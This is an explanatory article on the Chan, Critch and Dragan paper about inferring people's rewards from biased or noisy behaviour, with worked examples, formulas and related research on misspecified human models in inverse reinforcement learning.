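# "Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference" by Chan, Critch and Dragan

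## Reward inference and how the paper models irrational people

"Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference" is a 2021 paper by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, about machines that infer what people want from what they do. To do this, a machine needs a model of how people's wants lead to actions, and the usual model assumes that people choose well apart from random error. Real people also make systematic errors, such as overestimating their luck or choosing a nearer reward over a better one further off. The paper finds that if the machine has a correct model of a person's irrationality, it can learn more about what that person wants than it could from a perfectly rational person. But if it treats a systematic bias as random error, its estimate can end up worse than its initial guess.

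Chan, Critch and Dragan posted the paper on arXiv in November 2021. An earlier version had the title "The impacts of known and unknown demonstrator irrationality on reward inference". A year later, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) adopted the paper's way of describing biases in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* and cited it as a preprint. Chan, Critch and Dragan's paper is an analysis, mostly of small simulated worlds, and contains no algorithm that an engineer could use directly.

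### From behaviour to reward

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a score, called a reward, and a machine learns by trial and error to behave in ways that earn a high one. This works for chess, but it works less well when it is unclear what score to write, as with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples from *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026). Reward inference instead starts from a person's behaviour and estimates the reward they were pursuing. When the behaviour consists of demonstrations, researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

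The paper models sequential choice as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states, actions, probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward for each move, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by $\gamma$. The learner, the machine that infers the reward, is given everything except the reward parameter $\theta$, which is one number or a short list of numbers missing from the reward's known general form. In one of the paper's tasks, a driver merges into traffic, $\theta$ is the weight the driver puts on holding a target speed, and the learner has four candidate values for it.

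A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A planner, as Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, define it, is a map from reward parameters to policies: put in what a person wants, and out comes how that person behaves. With a planner in hand, inference is an application of Bayes' rule. The learner begins with a prior, a probability for each candidate $\theta$. It then watches a trajectory $\tau$, a run of states and actions, and asks of each candidate how likely a person with that reward would have been to act this way:

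$$P(\theta \mid \tau) = \frac{P(\theta)\,\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,\prod_t \pi_{\theta'}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy the planner returns for $\theta$. The result is the posterior over $\theta$. The transition probabilities cancel because they are the same for every candidate $\theta$.

The formula depends on the planner, and behaviour alone does not determine which planner is right. As Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, the same actions can come from several pairs of reward and planning process, so the learner has to assume something about how the person plans. Even with the right planner, several rewards may explain the behaviour equally well. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*,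 van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) describe a family of such rewards, in which adding a bonus for being in a state and subtracting the discounted expected bonus of the next state changes none of the person's choices. A Bayesian learner keeps its probability spread over rewards that are tied in this way.

The default planner in the field is Boltzmann-rational, or noisily rational:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a')\big)}$$

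$Q(s,a)$ is the discounted reward the person can expect after taking $a$ in $s$ and then following the same policy. The constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At $\beta = 0$, every action is equally likely. At $\beta = 1$, an action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and at $\beta = 10$ it is about 22,000 times as likely. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the person becomes rational.

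The noise is useful in practice because people do sometimes take worse actions, which makes strict optimality too restrictive for real data, as van der Laan and colleagues note. If the learner assumed a strictly rational planner, a single slip would have probability zero given the true $\theta$, and the learner would permanently rule out the true $\theta$. Economists arrived at the same formula but interpreted it differently. Rawat and Rust explain that, in the economists' version, the person always chooses perfectly but responds to passing tastes that only they can observe, so their choices look random only to an onlooker. Chan, Critch and Dragan follow the older IRL reading and treat the noise as error. This makes a Boltzmann-rational person mildly irrational by their definition, under which a rational planner always maximises expected reward and an irrational one falls short for at least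 one value of $\theta$.

### Why not just copy the person?

If a machine will only face the situations in which it watched people act, it can copy their policy and ignore the reward. Copying fails when the surroundings or the machine's own body change. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) in which one method trained a simulated four-legged ant to match an expert's behaviour, and another inferred a reward from that behaviour. When the experimenters disabled two of the legs, the ant trained to imitate failed completely, while the inferred reward let the ant learn a new, crawling gait. Hong and colleagues give the same reason for inferring rewards, since designers often do not know in advance where the machine will have to work.

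The appendix of the 2021 paper contains a proof that in some cases the machine needs to know the exact reward parameter. The example has two states, A and B, and two actions. Arriving in A gives a reward of $\theta$, a whole number from 1 up to some maximum. Arriving in B gives a reward of 0 after the first action and $-1$ after the second. In the original world the first action always leads to A and the second always to B, so a rational person takes the first action whatever $\theta$ is. A machine that copies that person perfectly follows only one rule, "always take the first action".

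Now change the transition probabilities. The first action leads to B, for a sure 0. The second has become a gamble: with probability $2/(2i+1)$ it leads to A, and otherwise to B, where $i$ is a whole number that labels the new world. Its expected reward is

$$\frac{2\theta - 2i + 1}{2i+1}$$

which is above zero when $\theta$ is at least $i$ and below zero otherwise. For a person with $\theta = 3$ the gamble is worth $1/7$ in world 3, so it is right to take it, and $-1/9$ in world 4, so it is wrong. A machine that has to act well in all of these worlds must know $\theta$ to the unit, and the copied rule carries no information about it. The authors built this case for the purpose, of course. In most tasks a rough estimate would serve.

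### Eight ways to get the Bellman update wrong

Psychologists have catalogued a great many biases, some of them only in words. To compare them, Chan, Critch and Dragan wrote each as a change to one equation, the Bellman update, by which a rational planner works out what each state is worth:

$$V_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r_\theta(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\,\big]$$

The calculation starts with a guess, such as $V_0 = 0$ for every state. Each round sets a state's value to the highest total any action gives, where the total is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads. For any two starting guesses, each round shrinks the largest gap between their values to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so the values converge to the same answer from any start. The simulations stopped once every value changed by less than 0.001 in a round. The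 rational policy then takes the action with the highest total in each state.

**The maximum.** A Boltzmann-rational person does not reliably take the best action, so the maximum gives way to an average over actions, weighted by how likely the person is to take each. With $Q_i(s,a)$ for the sum to the right of the maximum,

$$V_{i+1}(s) = \frac{\sum_a Q_i(s,a)\,\exp\big(\beta\,Q_i(s,a)\big)}{\sum_a \exp\big(\beta\,Q_i(s,a)\big)}$$

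The person's valuations thus account for the mistakes they will make later. Giles and Chan note that this definition does not always determine a single policy.

**The transition probabilities.** Under the illusion of control, a person believes that the world is more predictable than it is. The model raises every probability to a power $n$ and rescales, so that with $n = 2$ a move that works 80% of the time seems to work 94% of the time. Optimism and pessimism tilt the probabilities by how good the outcome would be:

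$$P_\omega(s' \mid s,a) \;\propto\; P(s' \mid s,a)\,\exp\Big(\omega\,\big[\,r_\theta(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\,\big]\Big)$$

A person is an optimist if $\omega$ is positive and a pessimist if it is negative. Offered a fair coin toss between an outcome worth 1 and an outcome worth 0, a person with $\omega = 1$ plans as if the chance of winning were 73%, and a person with $\omega = -1$ plans as if it were 27%.

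Prospect bias, based on the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, changes the reward. It shrinks large gains and losses and makes a loss weigh more than an equal gain.

An extremal planner replaces the sum of rewards with something close to the highest reward along the way. This is consistent with findings that people judge a past experience largely by its peak.

**The discounting.** Myopia comes in two simple forms. One keeps the equation and swaps in a lower discount rate $\gamma' < \gamma$:

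$$V_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r_\theta(s,a,s') + \gamma' V_i(s')\,\big]$$

The other model keeps the true $\gamma$ but starts from $V_0 = 0$ and stops after $h$ rounds, so the person acts on $V_h$ and never counts a reward more than $h$ steps away. Hyperbolic discounting makes a reward's value drop steeply over the first few steps of delay and more gently after that.

One can object that some of these are tastes rather than mistakes. Perhaps a person who discounts heavily just cares less about next year, and a person who hates losses has a reward that reflects this. Economists count the discount rate among the preferences and beliefs behind a person's choices, though Rawat and Rust report that economists often assume its value in advance and estimate it only in some cases. Van der Laan and colleagues also assume it, because choices do not reveal it without further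 assumptions or information. Chan, Critch and Dragan avoid the dispute by stipulating the true reward and the true $\gamma$ in the MDP and treating any departure from them as an error. This works in a simulation, where somebody has set both, but deciding what counts as an error for a real person requires a judgement about which of their tendencies they would endorse.

### One choice, worked by hand

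Suppose a hungry person stands at a junction. One step to the left is a vending machine with a snack worth 1. To the right is a corridor with a café three steps along it, which serves a meal worth $\theta = 4$. The person never turns back after entering the corridor, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. The Bellman update, starting from zero, runs as follows.

| Round | Value of the last corridor cell | Value of the first corridor cell | Turning left | Turning right |
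|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.6 | 1 | 3.24 |

Each round of the calculation carries the meal's value back one cell, so it reaches the junction in the third round. A rational person turns right, because turning right is worth 3.24 and turning left is worth 1. A person with a horizon of $h = 2$ stops the calculation one round too early and turns left, and would do so even if the meal were worth 1,000. For a person with the other kind of myopia, with $\gamma' = 0.4$, the meal is worth $0.4^2 \times 4 = 0.64$ at the junction. This person also turns left, but would go to the café for a meal worth more than 6.25. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ turns right about 90% of the time.

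Suppose a learner gives $\theta = 1$ and $\theta = 4$ equal probability, then sees someone turn left. If it assumes the Boltzmann planner, a left turn has probability 0.55 when $\theta = 1$ and 0.10 when $\theta = 4$, so Bayes' rule lowers the probability of $\theta = 4$ from 50% to 15%. If it assumes the two-step horizon, the person would have turned left in either case, so the probability stays at 50%.

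### Why the people are simulated

The paper's experiments follow this pattern on a larger scale. Chan, Critch and Dragan pick a true $\theta$, run one of the altered updates to get a biased policy, and pass that policy's behaviour to a learner. Then they check how much probability the learner assigns to the true $\theta$.

Real volunteers could not replace the simulated ones, because an experimenter cannot give one volunteer an illusion of control and the next a five-step horizon while holding all else equal. A real person's true reward is also unknown, so there would be nothing to check the inferred reward against. Giles and Chan, who simulated their demonstrators for the same reason, say that ideally they would know real people's rewards beforehand. A game partly solves this problem, since the experimenter can set the goal, but the player may still care about something besides the score.

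Each simulated person in the paper has one bias, which stays at the same strength in every situation. A real driver might be optimistic, short-sighted and loss-averse on the same trip, and the paper does not test such mixtures. A single bias can also vary with the situation. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that people plan less far ahead under time pressure and stop exploring a line of thought when it runs into a large loss. They built a model in which the depth of planning depends on the state, and tested it on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. It predicted the next action correctly 65% of the time on the road and 72% on the highway, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. The study had no true reward to compare against, so the better predictions do not show that the inferred reward was more accurate.

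The simulated people also know exactly what they want. Giles and Chan give the example of someone trying a new genre of music, who doesn't yet know what they like and whose choices change as they find out. None of the altered updates describes this, because each returns one fixed policy for each $\theta$. In the simplest case they studied, a person who has tried neither apples nor bananas chooses between two actions, where one usually leads to an apple and the other to a banana. The person makes the first choice at random, so it carries no information about the reward. Their preference begins to show only in the second choice, when they either repeat the first or switch.

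## How irrational behaviour can reveal more about a reward

A choice reveals something about a person's reward only if a different reward would have changed the probability of that choice. A rational person's reward can therefore be hard to infer, because many rewards have the same best action.

In the junction example, a snack worth 1 is to the left and a meal worth $\theta$ is down the corridor to the right. The rational person turns right whenever $0.81\,\theta$ is more than 1. They turn right whether the meal is worth 4 or 8, so their choice doesn't help a learner tell these two values apart. The myopic person with $\gamma' = 0.4$ turns right only when $\theta$ is more than 6.25, so they turn left for 4 and right for 8, and one observation is enough to distinguish the two. If the candidates are 1 and 4, the rational person's choice is more informative, because they turn left for 1 and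 right for 4, while the myopic person turns left for both. Myopia changes the value of $\theta$ at which the person starts turning right, and whether this helps the learner depends on which rewards it is trying to tell apart.

### Measuring what behaviour reveals

Chan, Critch and Dragan measure how informative a planner $d$ is by the mutual information between the reward parameter and the policy:

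$$I(\theta; d(\theta)) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid d(\theta))$$

The first term, $H(\theta)$, is the average log loss of a learner that sees nothing and reports its prior. The second is the average log loss of a learner that has the right human model and has seen the person's whole policy. With two equally likely meals, the first term is $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. If the meals are worth 4 and 8, the mutual information is the full 0.693 nats for the myopic person and 0 for the rational person.

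No learner can improve on its prior by more than this amount, for two reasons. On average, no set of probabilities has a lower log loss than the correct posterior, so a cleverer algorithm cannot beat Bayes' rule with the right model. And a trajectory is only a sample of the policy, mixed with chance events that are the same for every $\theta$, so watching someone act cannot reveal more than reading their policy would. For a learner that gives probability $q(\theta \mid \tau)$ to the true parameter after seeing trajectory $\tau$,

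$$H(\theta) - E\big[-\ln q(\theta \mid \tau)\big] \;\le\; I(\theta;\tau) \;\le\; I(\theta; d(\theta))$$

This measure doesn't depend on how well the person does, so there is no general reason to expect the planner that earns the most reward to also reveal the most about the reward function.

### The two propositions

An irrational person's behaviour can identify the reward exactly in a case where a rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about it. Proposition 1 in the paper describes a world where one action gives a reward of $\theta$ in every state, the other actions give none, and $\theta$ is always positive. A rational person takes the rewarded action everywhere, whatever $\theta$ is. An irrational person could instead follow policy number $\theta$ from a numbered list of all deterministic policies. With ten states and two actions there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ policies, so this person's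 behaviour can pick out one reward from 1,024, which is 6.93 nats of information. Nobody behaves like this. The person is using actions as a code, and the paper itself calls this kind of irrationality contrived.

Proposition 2 is more interesting because it concerns the Boltzmann planner, which the field already uses. There is one state and there are two actions. The first pays $\theta$, a whole number from 1 up to some maximum, and the second pays 0. A rational person always takes the first. For a Boltzmann-rational person, the future is worth the same amount $V$ after either action, so it cancels:

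$$\pi_\theta(a_1) = \frac{e^{\beta(\theta + \gamma V)}}{e^{\beta(\theta + \gamma V)} + e^{\beta \gamma V}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\theta}}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and four possible rewards, the probabilities of taking the first action are:

| $\theta$ | Rational person | Boltzmann-rational person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.953 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.982 |

Each reward gives a different probability in the last column, so anyone who knows the policy can solve for the reward: $\theta = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$. If the four rewards are equally likely beforehand, the mutual information is $\ln 4 = 1.386$ nats, compared with 0 for the rational person. The same argument works however many values $\theta$ can take. Rational behaviour shows only which action is better, but a noisy person chooses the worse action less often when the difference in reward is larger,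 so their behaviour also shows the size of that difference.

The learner needs to know $\beta$ because the policy depends only on the product $\beta\theta$. A person with $\beta = 2$ and $\theta = 1$ acts exactly like one with $\beta = 1$ and $\theta = 2$.

A bigger limitation is that the proof gives the learner the whole policy, meaning the choice probability itself, while a real learner sees only choices. In the example above, one observed choice yields about 0.046 nats on average, or 3% of the total. Telling $\theta = 3$ from $\theta = 4$ with odds of 20 to 1 takes around 200 choices. Telling larger rewards apart is practically impossible, because the person errs only about once in 22,000 choices at $\theta = 10$ and once in 60,000 at $\theta = 11$. The yield also depends on the amount of noise. It falls to 0.026 nats per choice if $\beta$ is halved and to 0.033 if $\beta$ is doubled,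 and it is zero if the person is purely random or perfectly rational.

### Random worlds and a frozen lake

The paper's experiments use trajectories of limited length to test whether the advantage remains when the learner cannot observe the whole policy. Chan, Critch and Dragan generated 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states and 2 actions, where every action leads to one of two next states with random probabilities. Leaving any of three specific states gives a reward, and each of the three rewards has four possible values, so there are $4^3 = 64$ possible reward parameters. A learner that assigns them equal probability has a log loss of $\ln 64$, or 4.16 nats.

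Chan, Critch and Dragan ran each simulated person ten times from every unrewarded state, for 3, 15 or 30 steps. The learner knew the person's bias and its strength and computed the posterior exactly, so none of the results could be due to a weak inference algorithm. Three choices between two actions can carry at most $3\ln 2 = 2.08$ nats of information, about half of what the learner needs. This is probably part of why the differences between planners grew with trajectory length.

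With enough data, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting that led to better inference than rationality did. At 30 steps, optimism with $\omega = 3.16$ led to the best inference, followed by "illusion of control" with $n = 0.1$ and Boltzmann-rationality with $\beta = 10$. An optimist with $\omega = 3.16$ who faces a fair coin toss between outcomes worth 1 and 0 plans as if the better outcome had a 96% chance.

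This ranking somewhat favours the biases, because Chan, Critch and Dragan compared each one at its best setting, which they picked after seeing the results, while the rational planner has only one setting. Luck is unlikely to explain the gaps, since the statistical test used about 800,000 data points. But the ranking doesn't show whether a person with an ordinary amount of optimism reveals more than a rational one. Many settings made inference worse, especially the extreme ones.

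The name of the second-place bias, illusion of control, is also misleading because it fits only settings of $n$ above 1. At $n = 0.1$, the person sees an 80% chance as 53% and thinks almost everything is a toss-up. The bias's success at this setting is therefore not evidence about people who overestimate their control.

The results were similar in a 5-by-5 grid based on the standard Frozen Lake test problem. A person crosses ice towards two goal cells, each worth between 0 and 4, and loses 10 for falling into a hole. Each move goes in the chosen direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. In some cells beside the hole, the rational person steps away from it whether the goals are worth 4 and 1 or 1 and 4. An optimist with $\omega = 3.16$ underestimates the danger of slipping and heads straight for the richer goal, so the direction of the step shows which goal is worth more. The effect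 behind Proposition 2 also appears in this grid, as a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 100$ behaves differently when both goals are worth 1 than when both are worth 4, whereas a rational person does not.

### Merging into traffic

The third test used a simulated road instead of a grid. A driver wants to move into the right lane while keeping a speed near 1.2, but two other cars are travelling in that lane at 0.8. The four candidates for $\theta$, the weight on speed, are 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. The driver plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. The 7-step driver is treated as the rational one, although each step lasts 0.1 seconds, so even this driver plans only 0.7 seconds ahead.

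Chan, Critch and Dragan applied two inference methods: an approximate version of Bayesian inference, and continuous inverse optimal control (CIOC), which searches for the single reward that best explains the driving. They scored the reward CIOC inferred in two ways. The first was the cosine similarity between its weights and the true reward weights, where 1 means the same direction. The second was how well a car does when it optimises the inferred reward, where 1 is the best possible score and 0 is the score for driving straight ahead at constant speed.

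| Measure | Horizon of 3 steps | Horizon of 5 steps | Horizon of 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (Bayesian) | 0.690 | 0.824 | 1.383 |
| Gain over the prior (Bayesian) | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.004 |
| Cosine similarity (CIOC) | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.350 |
| Normalised return (CIOC) | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.856 |

Simple arithmetic reproduces the log losses. Suppose the four weights are equally likely and the driver has only two recognisable ways of merging. If two weights lead to each manoeuvre, the learner is always left with two candidates, for a log loss of $\ln 2 = 0.693$. If one weight leads to one manoeuvre and three lead to the other, the learner identifies the weight a quarter of the time and is otherwise left with three candidates, for a log loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 = 0.824$. If all four lead to the same manoeuvre, the log loss stays at $\ln 4 = 1.386$. These values match the reported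 figures for horizons 3, 5 and 7, respectively, to within 0.003.

The reconstruction fits the paper's description of the driving. The 7-step driver always merged between the two cars. The shorter-sighted drivers did too, unless the weight on speed was high enough, in which case they drove off the road to overtake the car in front. So the whole gain over the prior comes from learning whether the driver cared enough about speed to leave the road.

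The learner also had help it would not have outside a simulation. It knew the driver's horizon exactly. Chan, Critch and Dragan tested CIOC with only one value of $\theta$, and they started its search from the true reward to keep it from getting stuck on a poor answer. A cosine similarity of 0.999 therefore shows that the search stayed near the true reward when it started there, but not that it would have found that reward from another starting point.

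### Was this a surprise?

Chan, Critch and Dragan say they had expected rational behaviour to be more informative, and call the advantage of irrational behaviour their most surprising finding. In *Post-mortem'ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* (2026), Chan traces the idea to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 proposal by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a person and a robot work together towards the person's reward. In that setting, the person may choose actions because they are informative rather than because they are optimal.

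Chan's first paper, *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), already contained a version of the result. It studied a person choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown average payouts. The person suggests a machine, a robot decides which one to play, and only the person sees the payout. One simple strategy is to suggest the same machine after a win and a random other one after a loss. A person playing alone this way wastes a fixed share of plays forever. But when each play pays either 1 or 0, the strategy is ideal for a person working with the robot. The robot can infer every payout from whether the person repeats or changes the suggestion, so it can use the best possible strategy for choosing machines.

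Over 50 plays on four machines, this team averaged 3.5 fewer wins than it would have by always playing the best machine. For the best strategy the authors tested without a robot, the shortfall was 3.2. The proof shows that the team can match the optimum, and the remaining gap arose because the authors' method of training the robot was approximate. Across 12 strategies, those whose first five suggestions carried more information about the best machine tended to do better with the robot's help (a correlation of 0.82).

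Looking back in 2026, Chan called the win-or-switch result "pretty obvious", since in a cooperative game it can help to tell your partner what you want. Propositions 1 and 2 are about as obvious, because the measure of informativeness ignores how well the person does, so there is no particular reason to expect rational behaviour to score highest. The simulation results are less obvious. Nobody designed optimism or myopia to communicate a reward, but most of the biases made behaviour reveal more about the reward at some strength.

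### Where the advantage holds

Boltzmann noise does not always help. Giles and Chan built an MDP with four candidate rewards, chosen so that a Boltzmann-rational person who already knows the world behaves identically under all of them. The learner therefore gained no information about the reward from 500 of that person's trajectories. It fully identified the reward from a person who was still learning about the world and whose noise was low ($\beta = 5$), because that person's behaviour changed in response to the payoffs they met.

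Their example with apples and bananas works similarly. As the link between action and fruit gets weaker, an informed person's choices reveal less, and they reveal nothing once each action leads to either fruit half the time. A learner that sees the fruit can still learn something about the beginner's preference from whether the beginner repeats the first action or switches. In a gridworld, however, the beginner revealed more than the informed person when choices were noisy, at $\beta = 2$, but less at $\beta = 10$.

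More recent theory concerns how much the learner must know about how the person chooses. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who knows only that the person's regret vanishes, meaning that their average shortfall from the best action tends to zero. They prove that no method can then guarantee a good estimate of the reward. Their counterexample is a person who always takes the first action. This person has no regret whether the first action gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, or all the actions give the same reward. The person acts the same way in both cases, so any estimate must be far from one of the two reward functions, however much data the observer has. The observer can still find a good action by copying the person's latest one.

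If the person is Boltzmann-rational and their beliefs about the rewards converge on the truth, however, the observer can recover the differences between rewards. They do this by taking logarithms of how often the person chooses each action, the same inversion as in Proposition 2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the error, which gets looser as the rarest action gets rarer. The same problem appeared above with rewards of 10 and 11.

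Exploration, like noise, can reveal more about a reward. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) show that an observer who knows the person's learning algorithm can estimate the rewards of the worse options from the period when the person is still trying them. They also prove that the estimate is worse when the person explores less. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) extends the approach to a broad family of randomised algorithms, but aims to recover the person's current beliefs about the rewards. Someone who is still learning acts on those beliefs, so without further information their actions can't reveal anything more.

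Myopia and hyperbolic discounting can set a harder limit on reward inference, even when the learner has the correct human model. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) suppose that the learner knows a noisy person's whole policy and exactly how that person discounts the future. They prove that if the person's discount between now and the next step differs from the true $\gamma$, every reward has an alternative that produces the same policy but has different optimal behaviour under $\gamma$. This holds in nearly any world where episodes have a bounded length and actions affect where the person ends up. It applies to most hyperbolic discounters and to people who use too low a discount rate.

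For example, a person can decline an offer and get 0, or accept it and get $a$ now and $b$ one step later. They value the later payoff at half its size, so accepting is worth $a + 0.5b$ to them. The offer could be a workout, with $a = -1$ and $b = 3$, or a late night out, with $a = 2$ and $b = -3$. Both are worth 0.5 to the person, who accepts either one 62% of the time when $\beta = 1$. But at the true discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$, the workout is worth 1.7 and the night out is worth $-0.7$. A learner that sees only how often the person accepts cannot tell whether accepting is good for them, even if it knows exactly how short-sighted they are.

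Skalse and Abate allow any reward that the states and actions can express, whereas Chan, Critch and Dragan give the learner the reward's general form and leave only a few numbers unknown. If the learner in the example already knows that $a = -1$, the 62% acceptance rate fixes $b$ at 3. The advantage the 2021 paper found in learning from short-sighted people therefore depends on having few candidate rewards as well as a correct model of the bias.

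## What a wrong model of the human costs

All the gains so far were for a learner that knew how the person was biased, but most learners assume Boltzmann-rationality. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) still builds on this assumption in a Bayesian method that can infer rewards from raw pixels. Chan, Critch and Dragan tested how much this assumption harms reward inference when the person has some other bias.

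### Treating a bias as noise

The test reused the random MDPs and the merging task. For each biased person, Chan and colleagues compared a learner that had the correct human model with one that assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 10$. The Boltzmann learner did much worse in the random MDPs, where its extra loss was far larger than the differences in loss between biases under correct models. It also did worse in the merging task, where the bias was a short planning horizon. Its loss could even exceed that of a learner that ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior.

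In the frozen lake, for example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to the lower goal because the upper one is too far away for them to consider. A Boltzmann-rational person would go that way only if the lower goal were worth nearly as much as the upper one, or more. The learner therefore infers that it is, even if the upper goal is worth far more.

The high value of $\beta$ may have made the result more extreme. It means the learner's model gives mistakes almost no probability, so the learner treats a single large one as overwhelming evidence about the reward. With a lower $\beta$, it would have updated less on the same mistake.

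### How inference can be worse than a guess

Let $p(\theta \mid \tau)$ be the posterior under the right human model and $q(\theta \mid \tau)$ the posterior under the wrong one. Since $-\ln q = -\ln p + \ln (p/q)$, the average log loss under the wrong model splits into two parts:

$$E\big[-\ln q(\theta \mid \tau)\big] = H(\theta \mid \tau) + E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid \tau)\,\|\,q(\theta \mid \tau)\big)\big]$$

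The first part is the loss under the right model, which equals the prior's loss minus the mutual information $I(\theta;\tau)$. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two posteriors, where the KL divergence is the mean of $\ln(p/q)$ when $\theta$ follows $p$. It is zero only if the posteriors agree. Inference with the wrong model is therefore worse than keeping the prior whenever the average divergence exceeds the mutual information. The possible harm is larger than the possible gain, because the divergence has no upper limit, while the mutual information can't exceed the prior's log loss.

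Suppose a near reward is worth 1, and a far one is worth 0.5 or 3 with equal probability. To keep the sums simple, delay does not reduce the far reward's true value. A myopic person always takes the near reward, so their choice carries no information, and a learner with the right model stays at the prior's log loss of 0.69. A learner that assumes $\beta = 2$ calculates

$$P(\text{near} \mid 0.5) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} = 0.731, \qquad P(\text{near} \mid 3) = \frac{1}{1+e^{4}} = 0.018$$

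and Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the value 3 from 0.5 to 0.024. If the far reward really is worth 0.5, the log loss is only 0.02. If it is worth 3, the log loss is 3.73. The average is about 1.88, well above the prior's 0.69.

More data makes this worse. After five such choices the average log loss is about 9.3, and each further choice adds 1.85. This person makes the same error every time, so the errors don't cancel out as random ones would, and the learner treats each repetition as new evidence.

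*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train AI models on people's comparisons of answers. It argues that neural networks can often cope with a lot of random error in such data, but that a consistent bias pushes the learned reward in one direction, and that more data alone does not reliably fix this.

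### When the model is roughly right

Chan, Critch and Dragan also tested learners whose human model was only roughly right. Some had the right type of bias with the wrong strength, and in many cases they still did much better than the Boltzmann learner. Others had the wrong form of myopia, with a low discount rate in the model when the person had a short horizon, or the reverse, and they also beat the Boltzmann learner.

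The near-and-far example suggests why. Suppose the near reward is one step away, the far one is three steps away, and the person looks two steps ahead. A learner that assumes a one-step horizon predicts the near choice whatever the far reward is worth, so it correctly learns nothing about the far reward from that choice. A learner that assumes a discount rate of 0.4 also learns nothing, since even a far reward of 3 then seems worth only $0.4^2 \times 3 = 0.48$. But assuming the right type of bias doesn't guarantee good inference. A learner that assumes a strict three-step horizon would become certain that the far reward is worth 0.5, and its log loss would be infinite whenever the true value was 3.

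Avoiding harm is easier than gaining from irrationality. Chan and colleagues say the gain still requires a precise model of the person. In the earlier junction example, the person with $\gamma' = 0.4$ revealed whether the meal was worth 4 or 8 by turning left or right. A learner gets the full gain from this information if it assumes any $\gamma'$ from 0.36 to 0.49. If it assumes 0.3, its model predicts a left turn for either meal, so a left turn is uninformative and a right turn is impossible under the model.

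### When small errors stay small

Hong and colleagues proved that tiny errors in the model of a person can ruin reward inference, which matters because nobody will ever have a perfect model. Their theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to fire a thruster. It applies to any set of observed actions and any learner that picks the single reward that fits them best. The proof uses a hypothetical person who behaves exactly as the learner assumes, except that under their true reward they strongly favour actions very close to the observed ones. The ranges of favoured actions are so narrow that the person's actual policy and the learner's model of it are almost identical by KL divergence. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameter can be more than half of the largest possible squared error.

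This person is even more contrived than the one in Proposition 1, because their bias has to fall exactly on the actions that happen to be in the dataset. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice.

They then proved a more reassuring result under a condition called strong log-concavity. For any action, plot the logarithm of its probability against $\theta$. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some fixed amount $c$, so it can have only one peak. If raising $\theta$ has started to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. With $\theta^*$ for the true parameter, $\tilde\theta$ for the best-fitting one, $\pi^*$ for the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ for the assumed one, the result is

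$$E\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; E_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

where the average on the right is over the states the person visits. The squared error in the reward is therefore at most proportional to the error in the human model.

With plenty of data, the true parameter under the assumed model fits the behaviour worse than a perfect model would, by exactly the KL divergence. The learner's estimate can't fit better than a perfect model, so it fits better than the true parameter by at most that divergence. The estimate is the best-fitting parameter, and under strong log-concavity the fit worsens by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance from it. So if the divergence is small, the true parameter must be close to the estimate.

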